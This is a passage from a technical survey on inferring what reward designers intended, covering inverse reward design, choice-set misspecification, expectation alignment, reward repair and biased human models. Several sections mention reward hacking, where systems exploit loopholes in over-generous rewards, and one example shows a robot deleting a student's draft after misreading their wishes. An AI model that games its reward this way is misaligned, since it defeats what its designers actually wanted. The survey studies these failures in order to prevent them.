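The denominator $\tilde Z(w^*)$ sums the numerator over every reward the designer could have written, which makes their probabilities sum to 1. It also keeps the inference from favoring an objective only because it adds the same amount to every route's value. Suppose one candidate objective values a delivery at 60 and another values it at 30. Every route is worth 30 more under the first, which multiplies the numerator by $e^{15}$, or about three million. Dividing by $\tilde Z$ cancels this factor, since the designer would make the same choice under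 either objective.

The sum in the coffee example has two terms, but in practice there may be infinitely many possible rewards, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum in two ways. The first uses a random sample of rewards. The second adds up over possible runs instead of possible rewards, which lets the robot use existing methods for learning from demonstrations. The robot then acts as though the designer had demonstrated the behaviour that the written reward produces, and $\beta$ becomes the number of demonstrations.

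### Acting cautiously

After training in a hall without a vase, the coffee robot enters a home with one. It still gives each objective a 50% chance.

| Route | Value if the vase doesn't matter | Value if it matters | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Long | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that maximises the average brushes past the vase, just as it would if the penalty were known to be 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample objectives from the distribution and choose the run with the highest worst-case value, which here is the long route.

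The zero point of a reward is arbitrary, which complicates worst-case planning. If we measure both routes relative to the short one, the short route always scores 0 and the long route scores −8 or +4, so the worst case now favours the short route. The robot needs a sensible point of comparison, and the average behaviour from training worked best in the researchers' preliminary tests. The training run is worth 20 under both objectives. Measured against it, the worst cases are −12 for the short route and −8 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route and protects the vase.

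### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could identify every terrain, including lava, and the researchers drew the written reward at random. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and instead saw 50 numbers for each square, which varied with the terrain. The researchers chose a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

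Robots that used inverse reward design and cautious planning entered lava less often than robots that optimized the reward as written. The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava. A robot that optimized the reward as written could mistake lava for the target, while the cautious robot headed for a square that both sensors identified as the target. Results were worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

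No human designer took part in the experiments. The simplest version used a randomly drawn reward rather than one somebody chose because it worked, so it tested whether the robot is careful on unfamiliar ground, not whether designers follow the formula. The only measure was how often robots entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The paper acknowledges that a cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

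### Which omissions the model allows for

Inverse reward design can represent a forgotten feature if forgetting it did no harm in training. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of a flight-booking assistant whose designer penalises price and stopovers but forgets to penalise overnight flights. The assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. It would have picked the same flight if overnight flights had been penalised, so the method leaves the designer's view of them open.

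Mindermann and colleagues have the designer choose between a few reward functions. For example, one would book a $6 overnight flight and another an $8 daytime flight. The choice reveals how the designer compares flights that are not the best available, which ordinary inverse reward design can't do. In simulations, even randomly chosen questions of this kind led to better decisions than the ordinary method after as few as five answers. But the simulated designer answered using the same formula the method used to interpret the answers, so the method's model of the designer couldn't be wrong.

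If an omission caused harm in training and the designer didn't notice, the model's inference is wrong. With the vase in the training hall, the model gives only an 11% chance that the vase matters. Using the students' omission rate of 56% would raise that to 36%.

The model treats a penalty of the wrong size similarly. If going around the vase loses the robot 8 points, penalties of 9, 12 and 100 for breaking it all produce the long route, so the method draws nearly the same inference from each, and a designer's exaggeration does little to distort the result. But if people systematically write 7 when they mean 12, the robot takes the short route, and the method infers that the vase is probably worth less than 8 points.

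The inverse reward design formula allows only one other kind of mistake, random error. Five of the 30 rewards in the Hungry Thirsty study failed even with food and water in adjacent corners, and the formula could explain those failures only as random error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and studies with people to future work.

### Combining rewards from several environments

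Inverse reward design also explains how a robot can learn from a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* multiplies the probabilities of the $N$ written rewards:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, \tilde M_i)$$

Take the earlier pair of homes, where the detour adds 8 and 20 steps and the designer wrote penalties of 30 and 2, so that the robot protects the vase only in the first. With $\beta = 0.5$ and one possible reward for each route, three candidate penalties compare as follows:

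| Intended penalty | Probability of the first reward | Probability of the second reward | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 94% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% |

Neither written number is near 12, but a designer who wanted 12 would have approved of the robot's behaviour in both homes.

The robot learns more about what the designer wants from a reward written for an environment where few rewards produce the right behaviour. In the user studies, participants spent longer on such environments, but the resulting estimates led to lower regret. However, the participants already knew the path the robot should take. The robot also planned with the average of the distribution, not the worst case.

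Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each written reward depends on the intended objective and its own environment, not on the other rewards. This condition fails if the designer starts each new reward from the previous set of numbers, or overlooks the same thing in each home.

Suppose the designer forgets the vase when writing rewards for five homes where avoiding it takes 8 extra steps. Each speed-only reward makes the robot treat it as about eight times less likely that the vase matters, so after five homes the robot puts the probability at about 1 in 38,000. But all five rewards reflect the same lapse, so the last four should have added almost no evidence.

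*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) applies the method to revision. The robot suggests an environment where the current reward might fail, and the designer revises the reward to work there and in all the earlier environments. The method treats each revision as independent of the previous ones, although people usually revise by editing what they already have. It also counts the first environment again with every revision. In experiments on a simplified driving task, with simulated designers and with robotics experts, the method found harder test situations and sped up reward design. These results are encouraging, but the suggestions could help people notice failures even if the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

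Multiplication can also go wrong when two sources conflict. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) describe a traveller who asks for the shortest flight but has usually booked the cheapest. Every candidate objective is then very unlikely according to at least one source, so the products are tiny, and rescaling them can produce nonsense. Their method keeps a broader range of objectives, including compromises between price and time, so the assistant has a reason to ask before it books. The method can allow for one source being wrong without deciding which. The researchers tested it only in a toy environment.

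### Options the designer never considered

In the coffee example, the method assumed that the designer had compared a reward for speed alone with one that included the vase. A designer who never thought of the vase couldn't have made that comparison.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger bag infers that they like bright packaging and high prices.

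The error enters through the denominator of the choice formula:

$$P(c \mid w^*, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, U(c'))}$$

Here $c$ is the person's choice, $U(c)$ is its value under the intended objective, and $C$ is the choice set. If the coffee designer considered only the speed reward, the sum has one term and the probability of choosing that reward is 100% whether or not the vase matters. The robot should then keep its original 50% estimate that the vase matters. If it wrongly assumes that the designer rejected a vase penalty, its estimate falls to 11%.

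Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. Regret here is the return the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the true choice set:

| Options the person considered | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
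| Included the best one | Some of the person's, the best one and others | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Lacked the best one | All of the person's, the best one and others | 0.228 | 1.64 |
| Lacked the best one | Some of the person's, the best one and others | 2.059 | 24.73 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so a few very bad inferences raised the averages. For example, a person might know only two bad routes and pick the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's model omits the worse route but includes several better ones, the person seems to have picked the worst route available, and the robot infers that they like lava.

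Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes this reversal less likely. This helps only partly when the designer forgot the vase, because a large set will contain rewards with a vase penalty, and the robot will still conclude that the designer rejected them. To represent forgetting, the method would have to give some probability to smaller choice sets that contain no rewards with a vase penalty.

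The experiment used demonstrations, not written rewards, and most choice sets were random. In one test, the simulated person had a more realistic choice set, containing only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava without reaching the goal, so the person had to demonstrate a long route through lava, and the regret was 0.666. Changing the choice set can therefore represent forgetting and narrow thinking, but it doesn't explain why a person would pick badly among the options they considered.

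### A mistaken picture of the robot's world

A designer may also leave something out because they think it is bound to happen. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a user who asks a robot for tea, expecting good leaves, but the robot uses the nearest ones, which are poor. Asking "Is that all you want?" may not help, because people don't mention things they can't imagine going differently. For example, people don't specify that tea should be made with water, but they could answer a specific question about whether they would mind tea made without it.

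Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, extend this idea to reward functions. In their model, the designer has a picture of the robot's world and writes a reward that would produce the expected behaviour in that picture. The robot tries to recover the expectation, not a "true" reward, in three steps:

1. It finds the best policies for the written reward in the designer's picture of the world.
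2. It lists situations that none of these policies enters, which the designer may want to avoid, and situations that all of them enter, which the designer may want to happen.
3. It looks for a policy that satisfies both lists in the real world. If it can't find one, it asks about particular situations.

Suppose the coffee robot's designer thinks the gap beside the vase is too narrow for the robot. They reward only speed and expect the robot to take the long route. The designer believes no policy touches the vase, so the robot adds touching it to the list of things to avoid and takes the long route without asking.

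Suppose the designer knows that the robot fits through the gap but forgets the vase. The best policy under the designer's model of the world brushes past the vase, so the method infers that touching it is acceptable. The method can recover what the designer left out because of a false belief about the world, but not what they left out because they forgot it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that sometimes no single reward can produce the expected behaviour both in the world as the designer imagines it and in the real world. In their example, one switch takes the robot to a safe end state and another takes it to an unsafe one, but the designer has confused the two switches. The robot can't act once it reaches an end state, so the reward can only score the switches. Any reward that looks right to the designer therefore makes the robot press the unsafe switch. The result depends on limiting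 the reward to the switches, since a reward for the safe state itself would have worked in both worlds.

They compared their method with a simplified form of inverse reward design on five kinds of grid task. The simplified method violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, depending on the task and grid size. Theirs violated none, as their proof guarantees, and needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average. The simplified method skipped the usual probability calculation, so the comparison isn't a good test of full inverse reward design. The designers were simulated and answered every question correctly, and the robot was given their exact beliefs.

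The general framework allows for designers who can't predict which policy a reward will produce. The tested version assumes that designers predict the best policies perfectly within their own picture of the world, so it can't represent the habit of rating states without considering how the rewards add up.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the robot know the user's exact beliefs. For example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to a museum. They expect to cross the river and walk through the city centre, because every route they can imagine passes those places. The robot considers a set of possible beliefs, finds the places that a user with each belief would think unavoidable, and asks about them only when it can't include them all.

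In simulations on eight-by-eight grids, the method asked 3.2 questions on average, while asking about every such place took 11.6 questions in most environments. The method works for requirements that seem inevitable to the user, but not for a place the user knew the route might miss and forgot to mention. Tulli and colleagues say user studies are an immediate next step.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

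All these methods need information about the designer's situation, such as the training environment or the designer's beliefs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) makes the simpler assumption that written rewards are mostly right and that their harmful mistakes are usually to rate some behaviour too highly.

Their method keeps the written reward and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

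$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The robot trains on the current reward. A person then compares its runs with runs from a reference policy, such as one based on simple rules or a few human demonstrations. The method learns the correction by minimising

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal L^{+} + \lambda_2 \mathcal L^{-}$$

The first term makes the corrected reward agree with the person's comparisons. The second discourages changes to the scores of runs that the written reward already ranked correctly. The third applies to pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly. It discourages changes to the score of the run the person preferred, so the method tends to lower the score of the other run.

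The coffee robot's speed reward favours the short route by 8 points. If the person prefers the long route because it protects the vase, the method could take more than 8 points from the short route or add more than 8 to the long one. Lowering the score for brushing past the vase is more targeted, because a bonus for the long route might make the robot use it even when the vase isn't there.

A person's comparisons between runs can correct an omission, a badly chosen weight or a reward that the system can collect endlessly by repeating a loop, if the error shows up in those runs. This works without identifying which of these mistakes the designer made. But without a model of the mistake, the method provides no basis for predicting the same error in situations the compared runs don't cover.

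An overcautious reward, by contrast, rates good behaviour too low. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allow for this by gradually reducing $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so that the comparisons eventually outweigh the assumption. In one test, the reward overweighted the cost of insulin treatment and so penalised the policies that were best for patients, but their method still did better than the alternatives.

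The other three tests involved pandemic restrictions, motorway traffic and watering tomatoes. In all four tests, the method matched or outperformed every alternative by the end of training, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. The faulty rewards came from existing benchmarks. The researchers simulated the comparisons using the true reward and added random noise, but they did not simulate a person who consistently overlooks the same fault when comparing runs.

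## Is a wrong model of the designer worse than a simple one?

A method that allows for designers' mistakes can allow for the wrong ones. Suppose a designer writes a penalty of 7 for brushing past the vase, in a home where the detour costs 8. Two explanations fit that number equally well:

- They want a penalty of 7 and write what they want.
- They want a penalty of 12 and write penalties 5 too low.

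The robot should brush past the vase if the designer writes the penalties they want, and go around it if they systematically write penalties that are too low. Reading more of their penalties doesn't show which is true, because if they write 20 for a broken cup, they may want 20 or 25. This is called the *identification problem*, where the same evidence fits a person who wants one thing and chooses well, and a person who wants something else and makes systematic errors.

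Nearly all research on this problem concerns demonstrations, where a robot watches a person do a task, or comparisons, where a person picks the better of two runs or answers. The usual simple model, called *Boltzmann-rational*, assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones and that their errors are otherwise random. Inverse reward design makes the same assumption about written rewards.

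### Why the simplest explanation isn't safe

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Every possible reward fits that policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Watching for longer can't help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A robot that acts on one of these rewards risks at least half of the greatest possible regret.

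Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are very short:

| Planner | Reward | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Follow $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person wants to do exactly what they do |
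| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person hates everything they do |

A believable account of someone's wishes and biases is probably longer than any of these. It also has a mirror image of about the same length. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with each reward what $p$ would do with the opposite one. Then

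$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so a person who pursues $R$ with ordinary human failings looks just like a person who wants the opposite of $R$ and gets everything backwards. Program length depends on the programming language, so the claims about simplicity are arguments about reasonable languages and not full proofs.

The argument also applies to a person who writes an objective, because it needs only a rule that turns wishes into something observable. Here, the second row of the table represents a designer who writes exactly what they want. A system that takes objectives literally therefore uses one of the simplest explanations available. It would have learned the wrong behaviour from more than half of the Hungry Thirsty rewards in the hardest layout.

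Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a method needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about a person's wishes or errors that observation alone can't supply. They point out that people often agree on when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that humans share such assumptions.

### Learning the errors from examples

One such assumption is that we know what the person wanted in some cases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's errors from such cases instead of choosing a bias in advance. To show the danger of assuming the wrong bias, they describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A robot that attributes this behaviour to an excessive preference for immediate rewards may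 infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

Their first method trains a neural network on tasks with known rewards to predict how the person will act given a map and a reward. For a new task, the method keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the predicted behaviour matches what the person did. Their second method needs no known rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. Both methods assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks.

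Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned poorly, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. This favours simple models, although the problem was the network, not the idea of modelling errors.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner and train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' own benchmark, this method matched or beat the learned planner for every kind of simulated demonstrator. It also worked when a simulated robot arm gestured towards a goal without picking anything up. An arm trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with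 unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the method does as well as the behaviour allows.

The method needs a lot of data, however. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. With 80 tasks, 100 labelled states per task and demonstrations that circled the wrong spot, the arm closed half the distance on a simple reaching task but only 2% on a task that required moving an object. The behaviour must also come from the same distribution in training and use, so a network trained on one group of people may be inaccurate for another.

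For written objectives, the equivalent data would be a large set of objectives, each paired with what its writer wanted. The Hungry Thirsty study provides only 30 pairs, all for the same goal, and a network can't learn from them what people forget.

### A short-sighted person can reveal more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much a bias harms inference when the robot knows about it. Contrary to their expectations, they often found it easier to make inferences about biased people than about perfectly rational ones.

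In one example, a person on a frozen lake can walk to a near goal, or take a longer route around a hole to a far goal worth 4. The near goal is worth either 1 or nothing, and the robot has to infer which from the person's behavior. A rational person heads for the far goal in both cases, so the robot learns nothing. A short-sighted person who plans only a few steps ahead ignores the far goal, and walks to the near one only if it is worth 1. If the robot knows that the person is short-sighted, it can infer the near goal's value from one demonstration.

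Now suppose that the robot also considers a third possibility, in which the far goal is worth 1 and the near goal 4. The short-sighted person walks to the near goal. To keep the calculation short, ignore discounting and slipping on the ice, and let a Boltzmann-rational person choose the near goal with probability $e^{\text{near}}/(e^{\text{near}} + e^{\text{far}})$:

| Far goal | Near goal | Before watching | Robot knows the person is short-sighted | Robot assumes Boltzmann-rationality |
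|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 2% |
| **4 (true)** | **1 (true)** | **33%** | **50%** | **5%** |
| 1 | 4 | 33% | 50% | 94% |

With the wrong model, the probability of the truth falls from 33% to 5%, so the robot would have done better not to watch.

Chan and colleagues found the same benefit in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they valued speed, so the robot's estimate of the reward was hardly better than a guess among the four. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, and the robot's estimate was about as good as if it had narrowed the four rewards down to two.

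In small random problems, all but one of the biases tested could, at some strength, reveal more about a person's objective than perfect rationality did. The researchers picked the best strength for each bias, so this doesn't show that people's actual biases help. Perfect rationality is also a low standard, because someone who always takes the best action never reveals how close the second-best was. Random errors are informative because they can reveal this.

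When the simulated person had a bias and the robot assumed Boltzmann-rationality, the wrong assumption did far more damage than the bias itself. In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the Boltzmann model. So did a model that confused two forms of short-sightedness: ignoring everything beyond a certain number of steps and discounting the future too steeply. These tests don't show how well a robot would do if it mistook, for example, optimism for short-sightedness.

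### How much damage a small error can do

Nobody will have a perfect model of people, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. Take any model of the person, any set of demonstrations and any margin of error, however small. There is a possible person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the ones in the demonstrations, but whose true reward is very far from the robot's estimate. (The squared error is more than half of the largest possible.)

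For example, suppose a person likes low settings on a dial but greatly overvalues a narrow range at the very top. A robot sees them turn the dial to its maximum and wrongly infers that they like high settings. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the robot's model of them, but the robot's only observation falls within that range. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the person's bias has to coincide exactly with the actions the robot sees.

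The encouraging theorem limits the expected error in the estimated reward parameters $\tilde\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the true parameters, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real choice probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the model's $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Halving the error in the model halves the limit. The theorem has two conditions:

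1. Exactly one set of reward parameters fits the data best.
2. The real and assumed choice probabilities are both *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a parameter, the curve bends downward everywhere, by at least an amount set by $c$. An action that becomes less attractive as the parameter rises can therefore never become more attractive again.

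The second condition can fail in very simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

Even when the conditions hold, the limit can be too loose to be useful. For a person who discounts the future too steeply, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

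$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, this comes to 640. A person who always took actions to which the model gave a 1% chance would produce a divergence of only 4.6.

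Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then tested a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The closer the model came to the players' behaviour, the better the robot estimated the reward. But the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, and each model in the series was a direct step towards the players' behaviour, which real improvements in psychological models may not be.

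Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to both conditions because many rewards usually fit the data equally well and it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by numerical distance, because two numerically close rewards can produce very different behaviour. Using a measure based on behaviour, they find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor, or in how actions are assumed to change the world, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

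Potential-based shaping, the safe kind of hint described earlier, helps explain why. Give a robot's charging dock a potential of 100, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Entering the dock then earns 90, each further step there costs 10, and leaving costs 100. For a person who discounts by 0.9 per step, every visit adds up to zero, so these rewards never affect what they do, and an observer can't tell whether they exist. At a discount factor of 0.91, staying in the dock for ever is worth

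$$90 - 10 \times \frac{0.91}{1 - 0.91} \approx -11$$

If all three numbers were a thousand times larger, the person would behave the same way, but the total would be about −11,000. The hidden rewards are harmless only if the robot plans with the person's discount factor. Similarly, Skalse and Abate find that the usual ambiguity in an inferred reward is harmless while the robot stays in the environment where it learned the reward, but they can't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

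These are worst cases, and we don't know how often real wishes have this structure. A 2022 theorem by the same two researchers is easier to apply. As Schwarzer and colleagues summarise it, the Boltzmann model leads to the right behaviour in the long run only if the action the person takes most often is the best one. Random errors usually meet this condition, but a strong systematic error doesn't.

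### Trusting some judgements less

Some methods keep the Boltzmann model but trust certain judgements less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply this to the comparisons that people make between a language model's answers. With two answers to choose from, the choice formula given earlier becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

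where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the person's assumed rationality. A second language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each choice, and the method lowers $\beta$ for the suspicious ones.

Suppose three people prefer a biased answer and one prefers a sound one. With $\beta = 1$ for everyone, the best-fitting reward puts the biased answer ahead by 1.1. If the judge lowers $\beta$ to 0.1 for the three suspicious choices and sets it to 0.9 for the fourth, the sound answer comes out ahead by 1.7. But if all four people had preferred the biased answer, it would come out ahead at any positive $\beta$, because lowering $\beta$ weakens the evidence from a choice without changing which answer it favors.

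Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions that tempt people into known fallacies, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A model trained with the method gave the least biased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 2% after training with a fixed $\beta$. For biases the judge could hardly detect, the method gained at most one percentage point over the fixed $\beta$.

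The researchers simulated the biased preferences instead of collecting them from people. They also used questions with known answers to choose the method's settings and to correct the judge where it tended to be wrong. The method therefore still depends on outside knowledge of what counts as an error.

A surprising judgement may also come from a belief rather than a bias. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, even if they fear a crash as much as anyone. If the car turns out to be a poor driver, training on this preference could send it over the edge. In a study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed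 their preferences. The researchers also prove a limit on how much wrong beliefs can worsen the trained policy.

### When watching can't reveal a bias

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study when an observer can tell that a person is biased. Their simulated user chooses repeatedly between options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. Suppose two restaurants serve a good meal 80% and 60% of the time, but the user notices only half of the good meals. This user will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the rates were 40% and 30%. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish the two cases, however many choices they see. An observer who also sees how good the meals were can distinguish them.

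Confirmation bias is different because the surer a user is that an option is good, the more of its failures they dismiss. An observer can test for this by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly, since an unbiased user will soon switch to another option while a biased one will stay. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two kinds of user almost completely. Biechy and colleagues consider this far too disruptive for real people and say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. The test also doesn't work for the user who overlooks half of the good meals, because that user and an unbiased one would both see every forced failure as a failure.

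A designer whose penalties are always 5 too low is like the restaurant user, because reading more of their penalties won't reveal the error. Asking them to choose between runs might reveal it. If they prefer a run that takes eight more steps to one that brushes past the vase, they probably want a penalty above 8, provided their choices aren't biased in the same direction as their numbers.

### What carries over to written objectives

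Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover inverse reward design, even in the coffee example. When the training hall has no vase, every penalty the designer might have intended explains the written reward equally well, so no single estimate fits best. A method for written objectives therefore can't rely on this theorem to ensure that small modelling errors have small effects.

Chan and colleagues' finding that errors can be informative applies only partly here. If designers wrote exactly what they wanted, there would be nothing left to infer, and no error could reveal more. But inverse reward design allows for written numbers far from the intended ones, as long as the robot behaves well in training. A designer who mistakenly rates how bad each event feels, much as most Hungry Thirsty participants rated states, might reveal more about their priorities if the method interprets the numbers correctly,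 though this is untested.

The damage from assuming random errors seems likely to carry over. When the designer forgot the vase in five homes, inverse reward design gave a probability of nearly 1 that the vase didn't matter. As on the frozen lake, the robot would have done better to learn nothing. Correcting for a specific error can also do harm if designers don't make that error.

Nobody seems to have measured either kind of damage on objectives that people wrote. The Hungry Thirsty rewards would allow a small test because the goal is known. Researchers could interpret each reward literally, with a Boltzmann model, and with a model that assumes people rate states, then compare how often each interpretation produces an agent that eats.

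## Which errors should a method model first, and how?

A designer model can't allow for every mistake people make. Each mistake adds probabilities that somebody has to estimate, and correcting for one that designers don't make does harm of its own. Four tests help to decide which errors to include:

1. How common is the error among people doing a similar task?
2. Do we know its direction? If not, a method can become less certain about the intended objective, but it can't correct its estimate.
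3. Can data reveal it, either in the written objective or in something else the designer could easily provide?
4. How much harm follows if the method ignores it?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that over-generous rewards explain most cases in a 2020 collection of reward-hacking examples. But people are probably more likely to report a robot that exploits a loophole than one that is too timid, so the collection may exaggerate how often errors make rewards too generous.

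The harm an error causes depends on how optimisation acts on it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a person who values several attributes that compete for resources, and a proxy objective that rewards only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. But if a robot's objective omits a vase that stands far from any route, the vase is still safe, because the robot gains nothing by breaking it.

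Other errors do little damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, for a common family of training methods, misjudging an output hardly matters if the system was very unlikely to produce it. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even speed up training, which might otherwise get stuck on such outputs for a long time.

Harm also depends on whether anyone would notice the error. In *AM-Bench*, leaving the goal unclear or unstated lowered task completion by 57.2 percentage points, which a designer would see at once. Broken constraints were much easier to miss, because completion hardly changed.

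| Error | How common? | Direction known? | Can data reveal it? | Harm if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Students missed over half of their relevant objectives | Yes, the feature gets no weight | Only by asking, or by testing where the feature is at stake | Can be severe and hard to notice |
| Fitting to the cases considered | At least 11 of 30 rewards in the Hungry Thirsty study | No, it depends on the cases | Yes, by testing in other environments | None in familiar settings, possibly severe elsewhere |
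| Ranking states instead of summing reward | 25 of 30 participants in the same study | Mostly, middling states earn too much | Yes, by comparing whole runs | From none to complete failure |
| Range-insensitive weights | People made about a third of the necessary adjustment | Yes, if we know which range the designer had in mind | Only by asking about concrete trade-offs | Grows with the change in range |
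| Overspecification | 36% of rewards and 13% of goals in one small study | Yes, the objective demands too much | Partly, by removing a condition and planning again | None at first, wasted effort in other environments |
| Rewarding presence over absence | About 3 to 1 by weight in physicians' rubrics | Probably, but the right ratio is unknown | Yes, by judging answers without the rubric | Possibly longer answers with more false claims |

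A method should model omission first, because it is common, it can do great harm, and the designer can often correct it by answering one question. Ranking states comes next, because it can make a system do nearly the opposite of what the designer wants. Fitting to the cases considered is just as serious, but inverse reward design already allows for it.

Range-insensitive weights matter mainly when a feature varies much more in use than in testing. Overspecification can usually wait. The case for correcting presence-heavy rubrics is weaker because nobody knows what balance their authors wanted, and the measured balance depends on the counting rules. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), for example, a criterion that mostly asks for content but also forbids something counts as absence.

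A method could also avoid choosing among errors. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system to do well under every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. This covers many mistakes at once, but someone still has to decide how much correlation is enough, which is also an assumption about designers. That assumption gives the robot no reason to ask about vases in particular.

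### A designer model in stages

Most of these errors belong to a particular stage of the designer's work. A designer model can therefore give each stage its own probability:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \sum_{z,\,v,\,\ell,\,E} P(z \mid w^*)\;P(v \mid z, w^*)\;P(\ell)\;P(E)\;P(\tilde w \mid v, \ell, E)$$

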